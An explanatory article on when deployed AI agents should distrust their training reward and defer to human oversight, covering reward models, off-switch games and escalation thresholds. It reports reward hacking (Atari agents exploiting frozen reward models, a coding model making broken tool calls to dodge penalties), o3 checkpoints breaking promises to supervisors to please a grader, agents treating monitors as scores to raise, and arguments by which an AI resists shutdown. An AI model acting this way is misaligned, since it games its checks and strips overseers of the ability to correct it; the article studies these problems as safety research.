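# When deployed AI agents should stop trusting their training reward and defer to outcome checks

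## What does it mean for a training reward to stop tracking what overseers want?

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as moves in a game, commands on a computer, or messages to a customer. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent acts, receives a score, and is adjusted by an algorithm so that high-scoring behavior becomes more frequent. The agent's overseers, the people responsible for it, want working software or satisfied customers, but they can seldom measure either directly during training. They therefore use a proxy, a measurable score that takes the place of what they want. Once the agent is working with real users, it can score as high as before while no longer doing what its overseers want.

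*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes the setting in terms that most later work shares. At every time step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. The agent's policy is the rule that turns the history so far into a probability for each possible next action, and training searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. The training reward, meaning the score used as the reward during training, may come from a formula written by hand, a suite of software tests, or a reward model, which is a second model that predicts how good people would find a piece of behavior.

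### How comparisons become a reward

Asking people to score every action of an agent in training would cost far too much. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked them to compare instead. A contractor watched two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. The reward model had to predict these choices. It gives every moment of a clip a predicted reward, and the totals for clips A and B, written r(A) and r(B), set the probability that a person prefers A:

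$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which works much like Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win. If clip A's predicted reward is 1 higher than the other clip's, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is about 73%. If it is 3 higher, the chance is about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model so that it gives high probability to the choices people made. Meanwhile, the agent learns to maximize the predicted reward, and people compare new clips of its behavior. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

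Only the difference between r(A) and r(B) enters the formula, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. A reward model of this kind learns which behavior is better and by how much, but its scale has no natural point for "good enough". *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) still starts from the same equation, and *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) lists the current uses of reward models: training policies, reranking and filtering outputs, automated evaluation, and increasingly the control of agents as they run.

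### A support agent and its judge

Suppose a company trains a customer-support agent using a judge model that reads each reply and awards a point if it seems to resolve the ticket. The overseers want the customer's problem solved without a hand-off to a human or renewed contact within seven days. Businesses use similar measures. Microsoft (2026) describes first-contact resolution as a full solution without a callback, transfer or follow-up, and the software vendor Richpanel counts a ticket as resolved only if no human replied and the conversation did not reopen within seven days. The judge model's only input is the text of the reply, so its score cannot take into account what happens over the following week.

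A real deployment shows how a training reward can diverge from what overseers want. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) trained several versions of a support agent for a referral program. One version earned extra reward for matching templates of human operators' answers. A judge model, which the researchers had calibrated against human annotations, favored that version over the final one in 74.2% of the comparisons that had a winner. But in a nine-day randomized trial with customers, the favored version closed 78.6% of conversations without a human operator, compared with 84.4% for the final version, and saved operators much less time.

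Closing a conversation is also a proxy, because the customer may have given up. Stoianov and colleagues tracked repeat contact separately for this reason. In a later test against the company's existing bot, repeat contact within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%, while the share of conversations closed without a human rose. The final agent's better closing rate therefore does not seem to have come from sending customers away unhelped, at least over two days.

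### Where the reward is when the agent works

What it would mean to "stop trusting the reward" depends on where the reward is after deployment, and there are three possibilities.

The system may still use a reward model while it runs. The support system could draft sixteen replies, have the judge model score them, and send the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-N sampling. It could also plan by comparing the predicted rewards of possible courses of action. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) reports a driving task in which the reward model had learned to reward staying on the road and off the grass. When two cues changed at once in deployment, the model could no longer reliably guide any candidate plan. The agent may also keep learning after deployment. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani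 and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor turns users' responses into rewards and ships a new version of its coding model, Composer, as often as every five hours. At first the developers discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. Composer learned to avoid negative reward by making a broken call on tasks where it was likely to fail, until the developers began counting such calls as failures.

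In all of these arrangements, distrusting the score means that the system gives it less weight, sends an ordinary draft instead of the top-scoring one, or stops the updates.

Often, though, nobody computes the reward in deployment, and the policy runs without it. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward in general is best understood as something that "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". A robot rewarded for putting trash in a can acquires habits of spotting trash and picking it up, and need not represent the reward at all. A support agent that learned to end every reply on a confident closing line will keep doing so after the company has switched off the judge. Since the deployed agent then has no reward signal to ignore, no longer trusting the reward means doubting the agent's learned inclinations in the case at hand and treating its good record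 in training as weak evidence about that case.

A model can also retain the reward as a belief about what some grader wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends causally on such beliefs. To measure it, the researchers further train two copies of one model on invented documents. One copy is trained to believe that the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other is trained to believe the reverse. Both then face a coding task that they can complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. A late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 model broke the promise 87% of the time when trained to believe that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% when trained to believe the reverse. For an earlier checkpoint of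 the same training run, the figures were 40% and 24%.

These were intermediate checkpoints without safety training, and the researchers had planted the beliefs, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a released product would do this. The results are in some tension with a strong reading of Turner's essay, but the conflict is narrower than it looks. Turner claims that agents will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake, and leaves open what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval as an end or as a means. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that the rival hypotheses about what drives trained AIs rest on the same justification, that each motive would produce behavior that scores well in training. High scores alone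 therefore cannot show which motive a given agent has.

Removing the reward model has no effect on an agent of this last sort, because its belief about the grader remains. To distrust its training reward, the agent would have to give its guess about the grader no weight where that guess conflicts with what its overseers asked for. Højmark and colleagues include a monitor in deployment among the possible graders, so an agent could also come to treat the overseers' own checks as one more score to raise.

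### Five ways to lose track

**Distribution shift** is a difference between the situations in training and those in deployment. For example, the company might launch a new product that the judge model has never read a complaint about. *GIFT* (2026), a paper on robots, distinguishes two weaknesses that a shift can expose. The reward may be misspecified, relying on something that only correlated with the goal in training, or its outputs on unfamiliar inputs may be close to arbitrary. Even a small shift can be enough, and *Preference Instability in Reward Models* documents cases where a rewording that preserves the meaning flips which of two answers scores higher. In 2018, Leike and colleagues knew of no principled solution and suggested either training on a wider range of situations or detecting unfamiliar ones and deferring to a human operator.

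**Over-optimization** can itself make a reward stop tracking what overseers want. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small language model write many answers to grade-school mathematics problems and let a reward model pick one. Accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Accuracy fell without any further training because the reward model had more answers to choose from, including more strange ones that it overrated.

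Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the item most. The comparison explains why the winning answer's score is too high, but not, by itself, why the answer is worse. If the reward model's errors were modest and equally common everywhere, picking the top score would still improve quality on average, though by less than the score suggests. Quality falls when the errors are concentrated among the unusual answers that a long search turns up. Khalaf and colleagues prove, under some assumptions about how the scores are distributed, that true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger, so it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

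The classic example comes from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, in which Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games with reward models that kept learning from new comparisons as the agent improved. They then froze the reward model from the best run, which had learned from up to 6,800 comparisons, and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The frozen model did not help significantly in any game, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agent found loopholes in the reward model, and the predicted reward climbed steeply while the game score collapsed. With live feedback, such exploits did not last, because annotators could rate them poorly as soon as they appeared.

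The researchers could see the collapse because Atari games keep a score, which they had hidden from the agent. Someone who saw only the predicted reward would have thought the agent was doing very well. Feedback often stops when an agent is deployed, as it did here, but the new Atari agent also trained for up to 50 million steps to maximize the frozen model's predicted reward. A policy whose weights no longer change does not keep optimizing in this way, so the example is a better guide to agents that keep learning, or that select among hundreds of candidates, than to a fixed policy answering tickets one at a time.

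**Goal misgeneralization** can happen even when the reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent that has to visit colored spheres in an order it does not know. In training, an expert bot visits them in the correct order, and the agent earns reward by following it. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that takes a wrong order. The agent skilfully followed it around every obstacle, collecting one penalty after another, although it could observe its own reward. It had learned to follow its partner, a goal that matched the intended one only in training, much as an agent in the game CoinRun learned to run right instead of fetching the coin. The penalties were accurate, and an agent that responded to them would have done better. An idle or random agent usually scores around zero in that environment, well above what this agent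 earned.

A reward can also be **wrong from the start**. In Montezuma's Revenge, human annotators penalized the character's death, which the game score does not. They also tended to prefer clips where the agent seemed to explore in a promising direction, and the resulting reward trapped agents in repetitive, fruitless movements. Their judgments mixed what they wanted with what they thought would lead to it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often have this flaw, whether people write them or a model learns them. A support judge would have it on a small scale if it learned to value apologies because they often accompany good service. The error can occur even when the inputs look familiar, and the reward model may make it consistently.

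Finally, **overseers' wishes change**. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes changes in what earns reward from changes in the world itself. In its grid-world example, the agent at first loses 0.0001 points for each step and 10 for hitting an obstacle. After the change, it loses 0.1 for each step and 1 for a collision. A twenty-step detour used to lose only 0.002 points, but now loses 2, twice as much as the collision it avoids. The walls and targets haven't moved, and an agent trained on the old penalties will keep taking the detour. Likewise, the company might decide that a human should handle every billing dispute, while the judge, trained earlier, still rewards the agent for settling them.

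### Three responses

In uncertainty-triggered deferral, an agent hands a decision to someone else when a measure of doubt passes a set threshold. For example, the support agent hands off a ticket when several reward models give its reply conflicting scores. In an outcome audit, overseers check what happened in cases chosen by a stated rule. They might draw two hundred closed tickets at random each week and find out after seven days whether the problem was solved, regardless of the judge's score. Abstention means the agent declines to act or answer, whether or not anyone else takes over.

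## Why would an agent that maximizes reward ever defer?

An agent that hands over a decision or declines to act may lose reward it could have collected. Whether it has any reason to accept that loss depends on how it regards the reward.

Suppose an action would earn the support agent 5 points, and the agent treats those points as the whole value of the action. Acting earns 5 and switching itself off earns 0. If it waits for a human who approves the action with probability p, it expects 5p, which is less than 5 unless approval is certain. Doubt about the reward does not change this by itself. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that an agent that can learn nothing more about its reward acts exactly as if the average of its guesses were the truth. An agent that regards human intervention as a random event, like a lightning strike, never gains by waiting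 for it either. For the agent to gain by waiting, the human's answer has to carry information about what the action is worth.

Few deployed agents carry out such a calculation. Neth (2025) concedes in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that nothing in the transformer architecture obviously corresponds to a rule like maximizing expected utility. A fixed policy may not compute reward at all. The calculation still matters for training, because a reward that gives no credit for waiting does not lead the algorithm to make waiting more frequent.

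### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this question in a small game between a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human, compared with doing nothing. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. The robot aims to benefit the human, so both receive U if the action goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't.

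Acting is worth E[U], the average of U over the robot's beliefs, and switching off is worth 0. A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting therefore yields U in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, or max(U, 0). Since max(U, 0) is never below U and never below 0, its average cannot be below either alternative:

$$E[\max(U, 0)] \;\geq\; \max(E[U],\, 0)$$

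If the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, waiting is strictly better.

Say a customer complains about a bill, and the support agent considers moving them to a cheaper plan. It estimates a 70% chance that the move is worth +10 and a 30% chance that the customer would lose a feature they depend on, which would make the move worth −20. Acting is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Switching itself off is worth 0. If the agent defers to a colleague who knows the account, the move goes through only if it is good, so deferring is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. Deferring is worth 6 more than acting because the colleague prevents an expected loss of 0.3 × 20 = 6.

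Deferring is still better if the agent is 99% sure that the change is good, since acting is then worth 9.7 and deferring 9.9. But the advantage has shrunk from 6 to 0.2, so even a small factor left out of the game so far could outweigh it.

### When the human makes mistakes

Now let the colleague give the wrong answer with probability e, whether the change is good or bad. Deferring in the original example is worth

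$$0.7\,(1-e)\cdot 10 \;-\; 0.3\,e\cdot 20 \;=\; 7 - 13e$$

Asking the colleague is better than acting as long as e is below 6/13, or about 46%, so the colleague only needs to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, calculated the value of deferring for any beliefs and let the human's error rate differ between good and bad actions. In the example, a colleague who refused every good change would lose the agent 7 points, and one who approved every bad change would lose it 6. A colleague who approves everything therefore leaves the agent with 1 point, the same as if it had acted alone.

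In general, let G be the expected gain from cases where the action is good and L the expected loss from cases where it is bad. If acting looks better than doing nothing, deferring is better still only when e is below L/(G + L). For the agent that is 99% sure, G is 9.9 and L is 0.2, so the limit falls from 46% to about 2%. G and L both come from the agent's own beliefs, right or wrong. An agent made confident by a misleading training reward will therefore see less point in asking, even though its overseers need it to ask more.

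Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a similar trade-off for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U. The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\, P(C)$$

where π′ measures how steeply approval rises with the value of the action, and C is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. Waiting pays when the robot has a lot of doubt and the human's answers follow the real value closely. Their counterexample is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and a toddler's presses on a big red button would have little to do with how well it was driving.

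In simulations, making the robot more doubtful than the evidence warranted strengthened its incentive to wait but lowered the value it produced, especially when it had many actions to choose from. The robot did best when its doubt matched what the evidence supported.

Neth argues that the off-switch game guarantees nothing, because humans make errors. In the example, Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking a perfectly reliable Alice first is worth 40.5. But Alice's answer could misrepresent what she wants, because she is misheard, lying, or deceiving herself. If the chance of that is more than about 1.2%, Rob does better to book without asking.

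Hearing Alice's answer would never make Rob worse off if he remained free to ignore it. But deferring means he can't go ahead after a "no", and with a 2% chance of a misleading answer, he would want to keep that option. Neth concludes that the incentive to defer depends on the agent's prior, meaning its beliefs before it gets the evidence. The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly, but a correct prior over those preferences may be just as hard to specify.

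Neth also doubts that AI agents will always value information. The mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information cannot make a decision-maker foreseeably worse off, but his proof assumes that the decision-maker maximizes expected utility and is certain that they will update by the rules of probability. An agent that gives extra weight to worst cases can reasonably avoid evidence that might mislead it. Exact updating is also computationally intractable, so a realistic agent should not be certain that it will update correctly.

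These arguments show that deference isn't guaranteed, but not how often an agent would fail to defer. Neth replies that a single failure could be irreversible, and that people often send misleading signals about their preferences. How much this matters depends on the task. A company can reverse a mistaken plan change the next day, so it could accept an agent that asks in most doubtful cases. It could not accept the same failure rate from an agent that deletes customers' records.

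Asking also takes time and attention. If consulting the colleague lowers the reward by c, deferring is worth 7 − 13e − c. With a 10% error rate, deferring beats acting only while c is below 4.7. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, imagine a household robot that asks whether to shut down before it picks up each mug. The robot would never do anything its owner didn't want, but it would be practically useless. Waiting may lower the reward further if a competing agent could act first. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether agents still defer when several of them interact.

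Repetition creates a different problem by giving the agent a reason to ignore a shutdown command. In Freedman and Gleave's example, a robot has 100 rounds and two actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. It proposes the bad action and the human tells it to shut down. The robot would obey in a one-round game, but here shutting down would forfeit 99 rounds in which it could discover and use the good action, so it stays on and does nothing for a round. The remedy is to give the human a third answer, "wait", which blocks the proposal without ending the game. If the human still chooses "shut down", the robot can infer that no other action is worth staying on for. Overseers of real agents could likewise use separate commands to veto a single action and to shut the agent down.

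### When the agent and the human see different things

Even a perfectly rational human may lack information that the agent has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that the agent then sometimes serves the human best by not asking, and that giving the human more information can make the agent ask less.

In one of their examples, a human wants to delete some files and an AI assistant has code for the job. The code is of type A or type B, and only the assistant can see which. The human's operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the assistant cannot see the version. All six combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

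| Operating system | Code of type A | Code of type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Not running it is worth 0. The two sides know each other's strategies but cannot otherwise communicate.

Suppose the human can see only the first digit of the version number. The best plan is for the assistant to ask every time, and for the human to approve on version 2 and refuse on version 1. The average payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

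Suppose she can now see the full version number. If the assistant still asks every time, she should refuse on 1.0, where she faces +1 or −5, and approve on 1.1, where she faces −2 or +3, for an average payoff of 7/6. But she now approves the −2 anyway, so asking about type A only loses the +1 on version 1.0. The assistant should therefore run type A without asking and ask only about type B. Her answers stay the same and the +1 is kept, so the average payoff rises to 8/6. She is better off than before, and the assistant defers in half as many cases.

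If the assistant could report the type of the code, the human would allow exactly the four combinations with positive payoffs. Always deferring would then be optimal again, and worth 10/6. Garber and colleagues prove the general result that an agent that can communicate everything it has observed loses nothing by always deferring to a rational human. But partially improving communication can reduce deferral, just as partially improving the human's information did here.

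These constructed cases prove that such reversals can happen, but not how often they occur in practice. The game also has only one round, and asking carries no penalty. In practice, the support agent should send the evidence along with its question, because a colleague who sees only "Approve plan change?" cannot contribute much, and one who sees a misleading summary may contribute even less.

### Where the doubt could come from

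In the plan-change example, the agent started with an estimated 30% chance that it was wrong. A reward model that scores the change highly gives only a number, with no estimate of how likely that score is to be wrong. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to derive this uncertainty from the reward itself. The method treats the reward a designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wanted, and interprets it in light of the environment the designer had in mind.

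They describe each path a robot might take by a list of features φ, such as how many cells of dirt, grass and lava it crosses. A reward function is a list of weights w, one for each feature, and a path's reward is the weighted sum w·φ. The designer has intended weights w\* but writes down a proxy w̃ after thinking about a training environment M̃. The model assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behavior in that environment:

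$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \;\propto\; \exp\!\big(\beta\, w^{*}\!\cdot\tilde{\phi}\big)$$

Here φ̃ is the list of average features of the paths that a robot would take in the training environment if it followed the proxy. The number β expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then turns this around and gives the probability that some weights w are the intended ones:

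$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp\!\big(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde{\phi}\big)}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\;P(w)$$

P(w) is the prior, and Z̃(w) adds up the same exponential over all the proxies the designer could have written. Without division by Z̃(w), weights that give high reward to every kind of behavior would look more likely than they should.

Suppose the training environment has no lava. The robot then crosses zero lava cells whatever proxy the designer writes, so the weight on lava is always multiplied by zero. Weights of −100 and +100 explain the designer's choice equally well. The robot learns a lot about dirt and grass, but its beliefs about lava remain at its prior, even if the written reward lists a precise number for lava.

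The robot must then plan in a way that takes the doubt into account. Suppose it samples three plausible reward functions, which value a lava cell at −5, 0 and +5. The average is 0, so a robot that maximizes expected reward would take a shortcut across the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it choose the path with the best worst case instead:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\; \min_{w}\; w\cdot\phi(\xi)$$

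This robot counts the lava as −5 and goes around it. Reward scales have no natural zero, so the worst case must be defined relative to a reference point. The researchers tried several, and comparing each path with typical behavior in training worked best. Taking the worst case separately at each step was also much more robust than taking it once for the whole path, because with a limited number of sampled reward functions, a single one may not be pessimistic about every kind of terrain at once.

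They tested the method in Lavaland, a grid world where a robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the simplest version, the robot could recognize lava, but the proxy reward had never been tried on it. Another version modeled reward hacking. Two sensors gave matching readings for every cell in training, but in the test, one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. In the harder versions, the robot had no category for lava and had to work from 50 numbers describing each cell. They counted how often the robot entered lava and compared their method with a robot that took the proxy literally.

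The robot that inferred the intended reward avoided the lava in both simple versions, while the robot that took the proxy literally often walked into it. The inferring robot did almost as well when the proxy was a linear function of the 50 numbers. Both robots did considerably worse when the proxy relied on a classifier that sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target. The classifier was likely to mistake at least one lava cell for the target, and the inference could use only the classifier's output. A reward model that scores customer support replies seems closer to this harder case, since its scores also depend on learned features that may misrepresent anything new.

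The method makes an agent doubt its reward in unfamiliar situations, where distribution shift causes harm. It protects much less against a reward that was wrong from the start, because it assumes that the proxy led to roughly good behavior in training. If a judge overvalued apologies throughout training, the agent would infer that the company really wants apologies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not cover systematic errors by designers. Their experiment also had no human designers, and in the simple versions they picked the proxies at random.

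A robot that always assumes the worst will also avoid a giant pot of gold if it has never seen one. The researchers expected that it would be better for an uncertain robot to ask the designer follow-up questions. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, built such a system, again in a grid world. The robot collects a batch of the environments it encounters and shows a human several candidate reward functions. For each environment, the human picks the candidate that leads to the best behavior, and the robot updates its beliefs before the next batch. It plans cautiously until the answers resolve its uncertainty. Liampas reports that the robot adapted quickly to new features.

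### When there is nothing left to learn

An agent that asks humans what they want because it is in doubt has less reason to ask as their answers reduce that doubt. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article from an explanatory website, objects to the whole approach on these grounds. It describes an AI with three theories of what humans want. The AI begins to act on one of them, notices its programmers moving toward the shutdown button, and concludes that this theory was wrong. It cannot tell which of the other two is right, and they recommend very different things, so letting the humans take over may look better than a compromise between the two. But the AI could also avoid shutdown, gather all the evidence it can about human wishes, and then act on the result. An AI that foresees this option has a reason to resist shutdown even before it has learned anything.

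An AI that is unsure which theory is right would have no reason to defer if no observation could settle the question. It would gain nothing from the humans' judgment and would act on the average of its theories.

In the plan-change example, suppose the support agent can study the account, instead of asking its colleague, until it knows whether the change is worth +10 or −20. Studying and then acting only if the change is worth +10 has an expected value of 7, the same as asking a perfect colleague. If the colleague errs 10% of the time, asking is worth 5.7, so studying is better if it reduces the reward by less than 1.3. Once the agent knows that the change is worth +10, asking a colleague with error rate e is worth 10(1 − e), which is never more than the 10 it gets by acting.

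That is harmless if the agent has learned the truth. But suppose the plan change breaks a contract and is really worth −50, a possibility the agent never considered. Everything it finds in the account seems to favor +10 over −20, and it becomes 99.9% sure of +10. The colleague then says no, but if the agent believes colleagues err 5% of the time, the refusal lowers its confidence only to about 98%. Acting still looks worth more than 9, so the agent goes ahead.

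Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch game paper, answered the objection in an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recorded in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell argued that an agent becomes certain of something badly wrong only if its prior assigned the truth zero probability. With a broad prior, it would converge gradually, and meanwhile act cautiously and ask permission. He said that "keep observing" is also an action, and that the agent should ask before taking it unless it is sure the human would agree. He added that if an agent slightly misunderstood what people wanted and gave them 99.9% of what was possible, it would still serve them far better than they could serve themselves.

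Yudkowsky replied that an agent stops asking well before it is certain, once it no longer expects further evidence to be worth gathering. He also expects any rule we can now write for learning human wishes to settle on something far from what people really want. If somebody did find a perfect rule, the AI would need no correction, but it still wouldn't accept any, so if the rule turned out to contain a mistake, nobody could repair it.

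The example supports part of Russell's case. If the agent treats each refusal as independent evidence, a second refusal lowers its confidence to about 73% and a third to about 13%, at which point it stops. It stops even though the true value, −50, was never among its hypotheses, because −20 was, and stopping is the right choice at either value. So the prior doesn't have to include the true value, as long as it includes one that leads to the same decision.

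But the agent might instead decide that the colleague has a fixed misconception about cheap plans, in which case three refusals would be the same mistake repeated and count for little more than one. Gleave gives the example of an AI convinced that its user loves vanilla ice cream. When the user asks for chocolate, the AI concludes that they are reluctant to admit their plain tastes. For Russell's reply to work, then, the agent needs both a broad prior and a roughly correct model of how people's words and actions relate to what they want. More data of the same kind won't correct a wrong model. For example, an agent that assumes silent customers are satisfied will become more confident that its customers are satisfied as more of them stay silent.

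The point about 99.9% assumes what is in dispute. If the small error is in the benefit people end up with, the point is true by definition. If the error is that the agent misjudges a few possible actions, the harm may be large, because a strong search tends to pick those actions, as it picked the overrated answers in Yu and colleagues' experiment.

Yudkowsky's claim that every known rule would end far from human values is a forecast, and neither side proved its case. His conditional point is more useful for present agents. If an agent defers because it is uncertain, it will stop deferring once it becomes certain, and it can become certain while it is still wrong.

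### Putting deference above the task

The off-switch game is based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a framework in which a robot serves a human whose goals it has to infer. The off-switch result assumes that the robot's prior and its model of the human are right. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argued that the first version of an advanced system may well contain errors, and that it should accept human correction despite them. According to MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the work, a shutdown command should depend on much less than a correct prior and model, such as a single module that engineers have verified.

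Designers can also make deference a goal of its own. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) replaces the single reward with five separate scores, for deference, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself. The weights are so far apart that no gain on a lower-priority score can make up for a loss on a higher-priority one. In the plan-change example, the task score lies between −20 and +10. If the agent loses more than 30 points for not waiting for the colleague, it will wait however sure it is that the change is good. This works only if the task score is bounded, since an unlimited reward could outweigh any penalty.

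Nayebi proves that such an agent defers in the partially observable version of the off-switch game, and extends the guarantee to longer tasks and to learned scores that contain some error. The agent no longer needs to doubt its reward to wait. It will also wait for a colleague who is usually wrong, though the agent in the original game would have had good reason not to. A deference score learned from examples is also a proxy, and a small average error on familiar cases is weak evidence that the agent will recognize when somebody is telling it to stop in an unfamiliar one.

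## How sure should an agent be before it acts alone?

An agent that puts deference above its task will wait when someone tells it to, but it still needs a rule for which cases to bring to a human. If the support agent brings every ticket to a colleague, the company gains little by deploying it. Under the standard rule, the agent acts alone when its probability of being right is above a threshold, which depends on how harmful errors are and how burdensome questions are.

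### The cost threshold

Let c_w be the cost of a wrong action and c_l the cost of consulting a human, mainly the human's time. Assume for now that right actions cost nothing and that the human always answers correctly. An agent that is right with probability p expects to lose (1 − p)c_w by acting and c_l by asking. Asking is cheaper when c_l is less than (1 − p)c_w, which means

$$p < 1 - \frac{c_l}{c_w}$$

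If a wrong plan change costs the company $20 and the colleague's time costs $5, errors cost four times as much as questions, and the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75% sure. The threshold is 50% if errors cost twice as much as questions, and 98% if they cost fifty times as much.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) applies this rule to agents built on language models. The rule derives from a 1970 result by C. K. Chow about classifiers that may refuse to answer for a fixed penalty.

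The rule needs an accurate probability. If the agent overestimates the true probability p by μ, it asks only when p + μ is below the threshold, which lowers the effective threshold by μ. An agent that is overconfident by 10 points will act when the true probability is 66%, where the expected loss is $6.80, more than the $5 a question costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. If cases are spread evenly over all probabilities, the extra cost per case is c_wμ²/2, or 10 cents for a bias of 10 points and 40 cents for 20. A small bias adds little cost because it changes only decisions where acting and asking cost nearly the same.

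An agent's confidence should be calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the agent is right, but it also has to distinguish the tickets the agent will solve from those it won't. An agent that solves 80% of its tickets and reports 80% confidence on each one is perfectly calibrated, but with a threshold of 75% it acts alone on all of them, including the 20% it fails to solve.

### Where language models set their thresholds

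DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the thresholds of eight models from four families. The models predicted real people's recorded decisions: whether guests kept a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan application, whether crowd workers labeled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user rated higher. As a robustness check, the researchers added a fifth dataset, on ethical dilemmas for self-driving cars, and every model escalated most of those cases.

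Each prompt included an accuracy signal, for example that a lender had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made a prediction and then chose whether to implement it or escalate to a human. The researchers fitted a line to the escalation rates at different signaled accuracies and took the point where it crossed 50% as the model's implicit threshold.

The threshold, meaning the accuracy at which the fitted line had a model escalating half the time, was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B, 81% for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, 85% for Mistral Small, 91% for GPT-5-nano and 92% for Llama 4 Maverick. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was above 100%, so the fitted line had them escalating more than half the time even at perfect accuracy. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold. The prompts contained no information about how bad errors or escalations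 were, so none of these values is a mistake in itself. A threshold of 53% suits a task where an error is about twice as bad as an escalation, and 92% suits one where it is about twelve times as bad. But a company that switches models may change its tolerance for errors without noticing.

To estimate the models' confidence in their own accuracy, the researchers removed the signal and looked up which signaled accuracy would have produced the same escalation rate. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Their average confidence ranged from 76% to 97%, while their average accuracy was between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's average confidence of 80% was close to its true accuracy of 78%, but its confidence was 38 points too low in one group of loan applications and 27 points too high in one group of comments. This method infers confidence from behavior, so it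 would also count any other effect of removing the signal as a change in confidence.

Agents that state their confidence can be much further off. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded on 22% of tasks. With a threshold of 75%, an agent that estimated 77% for every task would never ask.

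DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to move two of the models toward the 75% threshold. They told the models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, let them reason for longer, or did both. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model made the cheaper choice.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy signal only | 62.0 | 64.7 |
| Costs stated | 63.9 | 75.8 |
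| More reasoning | 61.9 | 73.2 |
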